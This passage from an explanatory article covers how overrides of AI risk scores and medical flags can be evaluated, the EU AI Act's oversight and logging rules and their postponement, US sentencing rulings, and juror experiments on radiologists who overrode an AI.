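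In bail decisions, outcomes are missing for the people who were detained, so a judge may learn that a release was a mistake but never that a detention was. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) uses Kentucky data to estimate that three of every four people jailed because of a high risk score for missing court would have turned up. The estimate is based on people with the same score whom judges released. If judges tended to release the more reliable people, those they jailed were riskier than the estimate implies. If judges chose no better than chance, the estimate is about right.

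There are several ways round this:

- A clinic can offer further tests to a random sample of the people whose flags it overrode. Testing half of the 410 would find about three of the six diseased people, and doubling the count gives a rough estimate.
- A court that assigns cases to judges by rota can compare lenient judges with strict ones, because the lenient judges release some people whom the others would have jailed.
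- An organisation can randomise who sees the AI's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what it believes is the first real-world trial of this kind with judges and risk scores.

Randomising the score measures the effect of having the tool. To learn whether an override rule helps, an organisation would randomise the rule instead, for example by asking for a written reason in half of the disputes and a click in the other half, and compare the final results for everyone in each group.

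### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to make decisions about people. Under *Article 14* of the Act, a provider must build such a system so that the person overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output in any situation. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to give a reason for an override.

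Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, includes the rules on records. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A screening programme that kept its records for only six months would delete them long before it learned which overrides were wrong. Organisations using the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

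The Act does not specify most of what a log must contain. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in compliance, checks logs for the AI system's identity, a time, the input, the output, the operator and a link to the software version. These fields would cover much of the sample entry above, but not the committed reading or the outcome.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The log must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Under the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon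 de Reya, the two people can come from the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator.

The system and the two checkers form a hierarchy, so a match must pass all three. Suppose 80 of 100 matches are right, and each checker confirms 95% of right matches and 20% of wrong ones. One checker would confirm 76 right matches and four wrong ones. Two checkers with independent errors would confirm about 72 right matches and, on average, less than one wrong match. In practice their errors will overlap, because both look at the same two faces and know that the system has proposed a match. The rule also does not address people the system fails to match.

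Lawmakers have postponed these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

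American courts have also relied on the right to override. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two rulings, by Indiana's supreme court in 2010 and Wisconsin's in 2016, that allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges keep their discretion. That reasoning is weak if judges rarely override the scores or do so unevenly, and without override records nobody can tell whether they do.

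### How jurors judge a doctor who overrode an AI

Override records can end up in court. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals store AI findings permanently with the images, and that 52% of respondents in a survey of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested how jurors might react by having 282 people read about an invented patient with a brain bleed. An AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist decided there was no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's answer visible, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When he had read it without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

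A committed reading therefore reduced the apparent blame for overriding a correct AI, even though the patient's injury was identical. The experiment didn't explore why, but jurors may see two readings as more careful or find it more understandable that a doctor stood by a considered judgment. Bernstein, the lead author, told AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, that reading twice takes longer but should lower a radiologist's liability.

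Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team, in which disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist's defence. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. A third did when they learned how often the AI misses disease in scans it clears.

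These experiments used one written case and individual yes-or-no answers, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. The AI was also right in that case. In the invented set, a reader who clears all 510 people whom only the AI flagged is wrong about ten of them, and each of the ten could produce a record of the AI's warning. Her lawyer could use the same records to show that she was right about the other 500, and the result with the AI's error rates suggests that such context can sway jurors. Without that protection, the safest course for her is to accept every flag, which would send 500 healthy people for tests. One of the researchers, quoted in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says patients bear the burden of unnecessary follow-up through anxiety and discomfort, and everyone else bears it through higher healthcare costs.
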